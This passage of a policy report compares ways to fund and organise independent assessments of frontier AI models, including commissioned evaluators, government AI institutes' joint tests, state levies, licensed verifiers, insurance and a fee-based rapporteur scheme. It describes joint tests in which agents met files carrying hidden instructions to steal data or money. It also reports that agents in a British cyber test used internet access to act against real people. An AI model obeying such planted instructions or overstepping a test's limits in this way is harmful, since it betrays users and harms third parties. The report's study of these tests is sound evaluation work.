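The inspection body would be modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, which Congress created after the energy company Enron collapsed. The inspection body could punish bad auditors, but it would need staff who can recognise a bad frontier audit, and would probably have to recruit some of them from the evaluators it oversees.

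They also see payment by developers as a problem to solve before the market grows much larger, and want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* calls philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead.

### The developers' case for commissioned assessments

Developers see outside assessors partly as a way to improve their own work. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), assessors can confirm a developer's results, test a model with their own methods, or supply expertise and staff the developer lacks. The forum says such assessments should complement internal safety work, not replace it.

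One argument for letting developers commission outside evaluators is that the evaluators can start early. A reviewer can help most while a developer is still designing its tests, because the developer can then fix flaws before relying on the results. An authority that learns of a model shortly before its release is too late to help at that stage.

Repeating all of a developer's tests also takes a lot of time and computing power, so the forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. For example, if a developer reports that its model falls just short of being able to conduct AI research autonomously, an outside team could repeat those tests. A model far below any dangerous threshold may need only a limited check. Because so few assessors are available, targeting tests this way could save more expert time than a fee would add.

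The weakness of this approach is that the developer decides which results are close enough to need checking. A flawed test could make a dangerous model look safely below the threshold, and nobody outside would examine it. An authority or the evaluator could instead randomly choose some results to repeat, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The developer would still provide the documentation and early access.

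Commissioned work causes the least concern when a developer is buying expertise for its own use. A company that hires a virologist to design a test usually wants the right answer, because a bad test could mislead its own managers. The conflict of interest grows when the company plans to use the assessor's name to reassure customers or governments, since it then benefits more from a favourable conclusion than from an accurate one. The forum's report does not cover assessments of regulatory compliance, so its argument for commissioned work does not support letting developers choose who audits their compliance with a law.

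### Whether evaluators should stay out of policy

Many evaluators also have views about how governments should regulate AI. Anton Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that this leaves them politically vulnerable. Many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that want governments to require evaluations, so those groups can appear to be lobbying to create work for their sister organisations, even if everyone involved is sincere.

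Leicht's example is California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Dan Hendrycks, a leader in AI safety, helped draft it while he was involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. The conflict of interest was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks the bill lost some political support because of it.

Leicht would separate doing evaluations well from deciding who has to order them. Evaluators would become more commercial and less mission-driven. Government institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the evaluation business would commission the evaluations and argue about where the law should require them.

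There are current examples of the overlap that worries him. METR's Frontier Risk Report recommends that the whole industry adopt periodic outside assessments of the risks from developers' internal use of AI, the kind METR had just performed. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for a much larger auditing industry, and its contributors include staff of AVERI, METR and Apollo Research. METR does not charge for its assessments, so wider adoption would not bring it fees, but it could bring influence and donations.

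An evaluator could reply that becoming a commercial company would replace one conflict of interest with another. The biggest potential customers today are the developers, and a company that depends on them has more reason to please them than a charity does. Leicht accepts that safety-focused donors have paid for work on future risks that the narrower commercial market would not support. His plan therefore needs governments or civil society groups with enough money to become major customers.

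Evaluators also have knowledge lawmakers need, such as how long a proper test takes and what access it requires. Apollo says it works closely with government bodies and bases its policy proposals on its research. If evaluators stayed out of policy discussions, lawmakers would get technical advice mainly from developers, who have a larger financial stake in the rules.

A narrower separation would keep most of the benefit. Evaluators could answer lawmakers' questions and publish evidence about what different kinds of assessment can detect, while leaving campaigns for mandatory assessments to groups with different funders. Finding different funders is difficult when so few donors support the field.

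Leicht raises another concern, which changing the funding would not fix. Dramatic findings about what a model can do attract attention, and they can also benefit developers, because a frightening result advertises a powerful model. If the company then releases the model and nothing bad happens, people learn to ignore the next warning. Leicht suggests that each set of results should lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from unrestricted release to no release. A separate body could weigh the results and make the recommendation instead of the evaluator, much as EMA's committee decides on the basis of its rapporteurs' reports.

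## Government AI institutes that share testing

Governments also test frontier models, mostly with taxpayers' money. Nine national institutes and the EU's AI Office belong to a network whose members have published three joint tests. The network is the closest parallel in AI to medicines agencies sharing assessments, but it has no equivalent of the European Medicines Agency's fees.

### Britain's institute and America's

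Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to computing power. Several of its leaders previously led teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The institute pays less than private companies do, but *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that it has still attracted top technical staff. Part of the appeal may be the chance to test unreleased models and advise ministers, which few private jobs offer.

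The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal measurement agency NIST. For 2026, Congress allowed up to $10 million for work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's current budget at $11 million and the 2027 request at $28 million. At $1.30 to the pound, the British institute has about $86 million, nearly eight times CAISI's current budget.

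American politicians from the governing party agree that CAISI needs more resources. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January 2026 that it could benefit from them, FedScoop (2026) reports. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

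Both institutes work on cybersecurity, but their other priorities differ. The British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and it also studies how well AI can persuade people. CAISI's planned work includes chemical and biological threats and the most capable Chinese models. It also drafts guidance on automated testing that organizations without CAISI's staff can use.

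### The network and its three joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

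| Joint test | Who led | Models tested | What the members tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages |
| February 2025, languages | Singapore, with Japan | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Responses to harmful requests in ten languages |
| February 2025, cybersecurity | UK | Not listed here | Hacking benchmarks |
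| July 2025, leaks and fraud | Singapore | Two unnamed models | AI agents working in nine languages |
| July 2025, cybersecurity | UK | Two unnamed open models | AI agents attempting 119 hacking challenges |

In the language tests, members translated the requests and had native speakers check them. Singapore ran the two models on its own software platform, Moonshot, and another AI model judged their answers. Staff at each institute then graded the answers in the languages they knew. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English. On average, 85% of one model's answers were acceptable and 74% of the other's.

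The July 2025 test gave agents simulated tools, such as email, and watched what they did. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent but included a file with a hidden instruction to steal data or money. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average and the other in 23%.

These scores are weak evidence about today's models, and the members cared more about learning how to test agents. Most of the models had openly available weights, so the institutes did not have to negotiate access to them. Sharing tests of an unreleased frontier model would be much harder.

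### Where the testers disagreed

The AI judge disagreed with human graders on 19% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu answers in the February test. In the agent test, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, they often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice.

Human graders also disagreed, for example over whether an agent should send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some graders gave every task a pass or a fail, while others often marked tasks as impossible to judge, which can change the headline pass rate. The Canadian team gave one model's pass rate in English as 57%, while the French team gave 60% for the same model. Leaving out about eight of the 156 tasks as impossible to judge would be enough to explain the gap.

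A three-point gap is also well within random error. The institutes ran each language and model combination only once, so a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Most differences between languages are too small to support a ranking.

Local experts found problems that the overall scores did not show. Both models seemed better at resisting hidden instructions in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team reviewed the agents' work and concluded that the models were less able to follow instructions in Farsi, including harmful ones. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

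The Canadian team also noticed that one request in the February test, meant to get a model to infringe copyright, involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping with the request was harmless there. A country that relied on another country's grade for this answer could have counted a lawful response as a failure.

In the July cybersecurity test, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran the same baseline so that their set-ups matched, then varied settings such as the agents' tools and the randomness of their answers. Several failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one challenge named the wrong file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's, although the agents could still have solved those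 tasks another way.

Even in the final report, the summary of findings has two models swapped. The detailed results show that more randomness hurt model E and not model F, but the summary lists the reverse. A government that read only the summary would choose the wrong settings. A second team would catch the error at once by re-running the test.

### A few institutes run most of the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* classifies each institute's documented role in the three exercises, combining the language and cybersecurity parts of each one.

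| Institute | Exercises it helped lead | Exercises in which it ran models | Notable contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | Language tests and the platform for running them |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | Cybersecurity tests and statistical methods |
| United States | 1 | 1 | The 14-language benchmark in the first exercise |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | Translation and Japanese-language tests |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | Repeat tests in Mandarin; cybersecurity runs |
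| France | 0 | 1 | New agent tasks and a different prompt for the AI judge |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | Tests of how model size and settings affect safety |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | Cybersecurity runs |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | Cantonese and Farsi analysis |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | Kiswahili analysis and ten new fraud tasks |

Singapore and Britain account for six of the eight leading roles. By the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, leadership was as concentrated as if about three institutes had shared it equally, and the work of running models as if about six had. Real concentration is probably higher, because the count gives one small experiment the same weight as running every test in ten languages. Official accounts differ slightly on who led the agent test. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a third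 leader, while Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and Britain.

The institutes have specialised somewhat. Britain has led the cybersecurity work twice, and Singapore leads on languages and on testing finished products. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot pairs commercial testing companies with firms that use generative AI in real applications, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. The smaller institutes have mostly specialised in their own languages, which is useful but doesn't give Canada or Kenya an area of frontier testing where others depend on them.

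Kenya's role shows the limits of shared testing. Kenya wrote new tasks about phishing and impersonation, which added local kinds of fraud to the test, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading rules. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya's staff were well placed to notice mistakes in a system they did not control. The records do not show whether Kenya wanted to run the models itself. Canada, a much richer country, had a similar role and may have chosen it.

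Dividing the work by language probably adds capacity, because OpenAI is unlikely to have otherwise hired a Kiswahili speaker in Nairobi who grades fraud tests to test its models. By contrast, developers and other evaluators also want Britain's cybersecurity specialists.

### Relying on another country's results

Institutes already rely on each other's tools. Several use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. The July 2025 cybersecurity test used a version of a hacking benchmark from CAISI, the US institute, although the United States did not take part. Sharing tools saves institutes from each building their own, but a mistake in a shared tool could affect the results of every institute that uses it.

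Canada and Kenya went further and analysed answers that Singapore's tests had produced. But there appears to be no public example of one government accepting another's verdict on a frontier model instead of making its own assessment. By contrast, 30 countries act on a single EMA assessment of a medicine.

Secrecy is one obstacle to shared testing. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Canadian proposal from the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul. Under the proposal, evaluators would be as open as possible but withhold sensitive details, including data on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards and successful ways around a model's safeguards. Publishing these details could help attackers or spoil the tests. Another country would therefore find it hardest to check work on the most dangerous capabilities.

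Governments could solve part of this by sharing results in confidence, but that requires political trust. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. Britain regained access after 17 days. A delay that long could use up all the time testers get before a model's release.

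An institute may also have to pause tests because of problems in its own work. In August 2026 the British institute reported that AI agents had used internet access during a cybersecurity test to take action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most of its testing in the week of 1 October. For several days the pause overlapped with the loss of access to new models. If nine other members had depended on Britain for cybersecurity results, they would have had to wait too. Australia and the EU's AI Office have run such tests, so the network has some backup, though probably not on the same scale.

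The network's first guide for outside evaluators, completed around the time of the Seoul meeting, may make it easier to compare results. It covers how to choose benchmarks, record test settings and measure a model's full ability. Although common methods would let institutes understand each other's tests, they would not oblige a government to share its findings or accept anyone else's.

### Independence from developers and dependence on politicians

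The main argument for funding an institute through taxes is that it can publish bad news about a model without losing a customer. It can also test models that bring in no fee, such as openly available Chinese ones. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer has little reason to pay for such a comparison, but a government needs to know how long it has before dangerous abilities become freely available.

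But AI developers also support the British institute. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to its Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI under control, and Microsoft also promised support. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the project's total at more than £27 million, so OpenAI's share is about a fifth. The conflict of interest is smaller because the money is for research rather than for assessing OpenAI's models. Still, managers might hesitate to offend a company that supports another part of their institute.

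A larger contribution may come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That is three times the institute's annual budget, though some of it could be computing or access to models instead of cash. If the laboratory also judges whether those companies' models are safe, it will need rules that stop either company from withdrawing support after an unwelcome result. A compulsory fee would carry less of this risk than a voluntary gift because the company could not stop paying.

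Tax funding also exposes an institute to changes in government priorities. The American administration's 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget by 155% while cutting NIST as a whole by 28%, not counting projects that members of Congress add themselves. NIST's laboratories would lose 14%. The House of Representatives' draft restored money for a manufacturing programme but gave the laboratories slightly less than the administration had requested. CAISI benefits from these choices for now, but a later administration could reverse them.

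A government's priorities can affect its institute's work as well as its budget. Gates and Szakal explain that CAISI's funding is meant to promote the use of American AI abroad and America's dominance over foreign competitors. In a statement about the international network, NIST (2026) promised that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests". Other governments may therefore doubt CAISI when it finds that a Chinese model is dangerous or that an American one is safe, even though a body with this mission can still run accurate tests and its staff have professional reputations to protect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Britain could act as an honest broker because it is not one of the two AI superpowers, although the September episode showed how much its access depends on one of them.

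Funding an institute through taxes or fees does not give it the right to test a model. The British institute has no legal power to make a developer provide one, and only new legislation could change that. Like METR, it therefore has reason to stay on good terms with developers. The EU's AI Office is also publicly funded but can demand access. An institute with that power and a modest budget might be more independent than a better-funded one that needs developers' permission.

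### What a payment between institutes could change

A government could pay another country's institute for part of an assessment, much as EMA pays the partners in a multinational team. A second round of grading is worth buying first, because most languages in the February 2025 test had few graders and little cross-checking. The agent test produced 312 records per language, from 156 tasks and two models. If a second grader spent 15 minutes on each record at €100 an hour, the grading would cost €7,800 per language, or about €62,000 for eight languages. The total is less than 0.1% of the British institute's annual budget.

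Payment could also let smaller members do more than grade. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* recommends that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise. With regular payments for fraud testing, Kenya could hire staff, buy computing power and repeat its tests whenever a new model came out. A grant for a single exercise would help less, because the team might break up before the next one. As of October 2026, the network had not published a joint test for more than a year.

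France's institute advises testers with limited resources to first ask which results would change a decision, and to run quick tests before expensive ones. A payment scheme could follow the same order, paying an institute a small amount for a first check and more only if the check found something worth investigating. The first fee would have to be the same whatever the check found, and someone other than the institute should decide whether to continue, because the institute would earn the second fee.

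Paying the strongest institutes would add less testing capacity. If Canada paid Britain to test a model for cybersecurity risks, it would mainly be buying time from the British institute's existing staff until the institute had trained more people. That could be worthwhile for a country with no specialists of its own, but it might delay work that Britain or another member needed more.

An institute that pays another for testing would also need a way to check the results, because a written conclusion is worth little if secrecy rules prevent anyone from examining the tests behind it. The contract could give a few cleared staff from the paying country access to the full records and the right to repeat some of the tests. If the model is not public, this would require the developer's agreement or a law that makes that agreement unnecessary. Without either, the institute could pay the full price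 and receive only a summary.

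## Laws and proposals to make AI developers pay for assessment

From January 2027, New York and Illinois will charge large AI developers for the cost of running the states' AI safety laws. From 2028, Illinois will also require each of these developers to hire an auditor. But no American or EU law makes a frontier developer pay to have its models assessed by experts chosen by a public authority. The table compares the main laws and proposals with a rapporteur scheme that would require this.

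| Design | Who pays | Who picks the assessor | What the payment depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund (proposal) | Developers, perhaps with donors | The fund | The developer's capital spending |
| Licensed verifier (proposal) | The developer | The developer, from those with a licence | The contract with the verifier |
| Compulsory insurance (proposal) | The developer, through premiums | The insurer | The insurer's estimate of the risk |
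| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The contract, but never the audit's result |
| Illinois and New York levies, from 2027 | Large developers | Nobody, because the money covers the state's own costs | What the state spends |
| Rapporteur scheme | The developer | A public authority | Each assessment, at a set rate |

### A common fund for assessments

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay about $10 million to $50 million. They say large American companies pay their financial auditors similar amounts. The Frontier Model Forum would bring in the first members and money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety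 Fund.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society groups. This would help developers comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Assessors would need good security and a record of finding weaknesses in AI models. They would have to stop assessing a developer after a set period, and would have a protected way to report interference.

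The fund's main advantages are that no developer could reward or punish its assessor and that the fund's income would grow with the industry's investment. In Gujarat, pollution auditors reported far more honestly under a system that included paying them centrally. Developers could also start the fund without waiting for a new law.

But developers could stop contributing just as easily. A fund with five or six contributors might hesitate to appoint an assessor its largest contributor disliked, and it could not make a developer grant access. A compulsory version would need a law and a better basis for the charge. Some developers build their own data centres while others rent computing power, so two companies that train equally capable models could pay very different amounts.

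The fund might also be too large for the number of assessors available. Suppose five developers contribute an average of $30 million a year each, or $150 million in total, and that outside evaluators and government institutes now employ 300 assessors at $400,000 each, or $120 million. The fund would raise total spending to 2.25 times its present level. If the number of assessors grew by one per cent for each one per cent rise in pay, there would be 450 assessors costing $600,000 each. The number of assessors would grow by half, and the rest of the new money would go to higher pay.

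### Verifiers with a government licence

Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* proposes a different plan in which governments license private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from them. The government decides how safe AI has to be, and the private regulators compete to find good ways of checking it. American bills call such a regulator an independent verification organisation.

The policy writer Dean Ball compares the arrangement to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned his version into model legislation. Joining would be voluntary under this version, and Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says companies that joined would gain public trust and more legal certainty.

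Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that any detailed rules legislators write will soon be out of date, whereas verifiers could change their tests as models change. Fathom also stresses that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice.

Several states have considered having verifiers certify AI developers. Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that a California bill, SB 813, would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed this session. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the approach. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it.

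A federal version would be compulsory. In June 2026, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act proposed that the director of CAISI, the US government's testing institute, license the verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce license them instead. The verifier would judge whether a developer's safety framework, governance and precautions reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This is a broader task than checking whether a company has followed its own rules.

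The FRONTIER Act's requirement would apply to very few companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supports the bill, says the bill covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on development over three years. Each developer could choose which licensed verifier to hire.

The Institute for Law & AI objects mainly to this choice, arguing that it would give verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. The small number of clients makes the problem worse. If six developers were split equally among three verifiers, each verifier would lose half its income from this work when one client left.

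The threat of losing a licence would discourage a verifier from being lenient only if somebody noticed the leniency. Suppose lenient checking raises the yearly chance of a serious incident at each client from 1% to 3%. A verifier with two such clients would go an average of about 17 years before the first incident, and might meanwhile have attracted more business than its stricter rivals. To catch the leniency sooner, the government itself would have to check the verifier's work.

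Carrying out the FRONTIER Act would take expert staff. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, lists the new Under Secretary's duties, which include setting minimum standards for developers' frameworks, licensing verifiers, writing conflict-of-interest rules for them and reviewing incident reports. The critique argues that the bill provides too little for an office with so many duties.

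The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would instead have federal staff test models and inspect every covered developer's safety practices from the start. Accredited private verifiers might later add to this work, but only the government could impose binding consequences. The plan would keep developers from choosing their examiners, but the government would have to recruit many more of the experts it finds hard to hire.

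The FRONTIER Act could also keep its licensed verifiers but have the Under Secretary assign one to each developer. Verifiers would still develop competing methods, but they would have to win work from the Under Secretary rather than from the company they examine. With a set fee, this would be close to a rapporteur scheme.

### Insurance as an alternative to hired referees

The Institute for Law & AI proposes that governments require developers to carry liability insurance. A developer could look for a lenient insurer, but an insurer that underestimated a model's risk might have to pay for the damage, so it would want an accurate assessment.

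An insurer may also pay for safety work that no single developer would fund. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, but the owner gains nothing from their safety. An insurer that covers most of the street benefits from the neighbours' protection too. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers would gain from a better test for dangerous capabilities, even if every developer could use it.

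Insurers, however, have been withdrawing from AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers use, how customers manage them, or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no reliable way to verify customers' precautions.

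This evidence mostly concerns businesses that use AI. A frontier developer would be easier to inspect than thousands of such businesses, and a law could require the developer to open its records to its insurer. But insurers would still have no history of catastrophic AI accidents to use in calculating a premium.

Insurers would also have too little at stake in the worst cases. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion, and a disaster would cost $100 billion. An assessment that cuts the yearly chance of that disaster from 1% to 0.5% saves the insurer an average of $5 million a year and society $500 million. If the assessment costs $6 million, the insurer has no financial reason to buy it.

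Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government insurance programme for AI disasters. Developers would pay a risk-based fee for each training run above a certain size, even if they never released the model. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently the developer uses it. But the amount of computing power is a poor measure of how good a developer's safeguards are, so the government would still need assessors if it wanted to reward careful companies.

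### What the Illinois audit requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's law nor New York's requires an independent audit. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that industry strongly influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

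The Illinois law covers large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with over 10^26 computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains two main rules on independence:

- neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other;
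- the developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

The Act does not define a financial interest, but it clearly allows ordinary audit fees, so hoping to be rehired the next year does not disqualify an auditor. The audit provisions do not limit the share of its income an auditor can earn from one developer, how many years it can audit that developer, or what other services it can sell to the company. They also do not require a cooling-off period for former employees. The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

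No state official licenses auditors or approves the developer's choice. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few specialists as subcontractors. That would help meet the demand for audits but also draw those specialists away from other work.

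The audit checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, and whether its internal controls are good enough. The auditor does not have to test a model. A developer could pass with a framework that sets its danger thresholds too high, as long as it followed that framework and described it honestly. The audit is therefore cheaper than a full frontier assessment and easier to repeat every year, but it leaves the hardest technical questions to the developer.

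The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with any redactions needed to protect trade secrets or security. The Act gives state officials a right only to the redacted report, so they may be unable to tell whether the auditor did a good job.

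A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. If Congress passes a law with equivalent audit and reporting requirements, Illinois can let developers comply with that law instead.

### Levies in Illinois and New York

Illinois also charges large developers for the cost of administering its law. From January 2027, they must file a disclosure statement and pay the charge before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The state's emergency management agency estimates its costs for the year and divides them among the developers. If the money runs short, the agency can add the deficit to a later year's charge.

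The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to cover the operating expenses, including indirect costs, of the office that administers it, but does not make them pay for an audit.

Neither charging provision gives a formula for each developer's share. If six developers split an office's $3 million annual cost equally, each would pay $500,000. If one left the state, the other five would pay $600,000 each and the office would keep its budget. A developer therefore gains little influence over the office by threatening to leave.

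Even a funded office needs time to hire experts. In September 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the first full-time hire for the state's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration opened on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit and was still hiring for it (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

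Large developers normally have to send DIGIT quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Eight developers on that schedule would send 32 summaries a year. The levy could pay for experts to read them, but the law does not require the office to test models.

Other charges on AI companies cover even less of the assessment work, and none of them funds routine independent testing of frontier models. The EU, for example, can recover its enforcement costs from companies that build AI products on their own models, but only when the products break the rules.

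### What a rapporteur scheme might cost

A rapporteur scheme could fund that testing directly. The example in the following table shows how the costs might add up, using assumed figures rather than forecasts.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Developers that pay | 6 |
| Full assessments a year | 12, of which the largest developer submits 3 |
| Separate teams per model | 2, under a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur |
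| Work by each team | 1,000 hours, or four people for about six weeks |
| Cost of an assessor's time | $300 an hour, or $480,000 for a year of 1,600 hours |
| Computing costs | $100,000 per team |
| Share of the fee kept for coordination | 20% |

The hourly cost includes salary, benefits and overheads. It assumes that the law gives assessors free access to the model, so the computing budget pays for other software and hardware. The two teams cost $800,000 for each model. Since they receive 80% of the fee,

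fee = 2 × (1,000 × $300 + $100,000) ÷ 0.8 = $1 million

The scheme would bring in $12 million a year, slightly more than CAISI's current budget. It would pay for 24,000 hours of assessment, or 15 full-time assessors. Another $2.4 million would go to the authority for appointing teams, checking conflicts of interest, running a secure computer system and supporting the committee that makes the decision.

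The cost to developers would be small. The largest would pay $3 million, or 0.06% of $5 billion in revenue. If assessors cost $600 an hour, the fee would rise only to $1.75 million. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would collect $10 million or more from each leading company, far more than this scheme needs.

Finding the people would be harder, especially when several developers released models at once. If all six submitted a model in the same month, the authority would need 12 teams, or 48 people, for six weeks, but the fees would support an average of only 15 people over the year. A shared expert pool would help because the authority could call on university researchers and other part-time experts during busy periods, if their employers released them at short notice.

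Using one team per model would halve the fee to $500,000 and the number of full-time assessors to 7.5. The authority could do this for models well below any dangerous threshold and keep the second team for harder cases. It should decide whether to use a second team before seeing the first team's conclusions, so that a favourable report can't be used to avoid a second opinion.

### When a developer delays a model or leaves

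The scheme works as planned only if 12 models arrive for assessment. If the authority employs its 15 assessors permanently and coordination costs are fixed, it can save only the computing costs when a model fails to arrive.

If the largest developer postpones one model until the next year, the authority loses $1 million in income and saves $200,000, leaving it $800,000 short. If the developer leaves, income falls by a quarter to $9 million and the shortfall is $2.4 million. The authority would have to dismiss five of its 15 assessors to balance its budget, although it had lost only a quarter of its work.

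An annual levy would make the income steadier. Suppose the six developers together pay a levy of $7.2 million and the fee falls to $400,000 per model, so that the total in a normal year is still $12 million. If a developer leaves, the others cover its share of the levy, as in the Illinois example. The table also shows a year with one extra model, when the authority has to buy another 2,000 hours from the pool.

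| What happens | Income, fee only | Balance, fee only | Income, levy and fee | Balance, levy and fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 models arrive as planned | $12.0m | $0 | $12.0m | $0 |
| The largest developer delays one model | $11.0m | −$0.8m | $11.6m | −$0.2m |
| The largest developer leaves | $9.0m | −$2.4m | $10.8m | −$0.6m |
| One extra model arrives | $13.0m | +$0.2m | $12.4m | −$0.4m |

The mix protects the authority best when a developer leaves. The authority's income then falls by 10% instead of 25%, so it has less reason to be lenient with its biggest customer. It could also save a small surplus in ordinary years to cover the remaining shortfall.

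The levy helps less with delays. If the postponed model arrives a year later, in addition to the usual 12 models, the authority loses $600,000 over the two years under either system, because it has paid for 2,000 hours it could not use. The levy only spreads the loss more evenly. Charging developers for late changes of date, as EMA does, could recover some of the money, but the charge should be low enough that no developer releases a model it considers unsafe just to avoid it.

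The mix also has a disadvantage when demand rises. An extra model costs $800,000 to assess but brings in only $400,000, so the authority might be slow to accept it or might review it less thoroughly. One solution is to charge the full $1 million for each model beyond the number that the levy supports.

If developers share the levy equally, each contributes $1.2 million to it. The largest developer's total payment then falls from $3 million to $2.4 million, while the total for a developer with only one model rises from $1 million to $1.6 million. Basing the levy on revenue would avoid this, but it would also make the authority more dependent on the largest company.

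### How frontier models differ from medicines

EMA receives many more applications than an AI authority would, so one postponement makes little difference to its total. In the example above, one model is a twelfth of the year's work. An AI authority would need a larger reserve for its size, and it could not rely on one company arriving early to offset another's delay.

Frontier models also become outdated much faster than medicines. An EMA review can take about a year, including the time companies spend answering questions. At the pace METR has measured, the length of task that frontier models can complete would double three times in a year. Customers might have switched to newer models before the committee gave its opinion.

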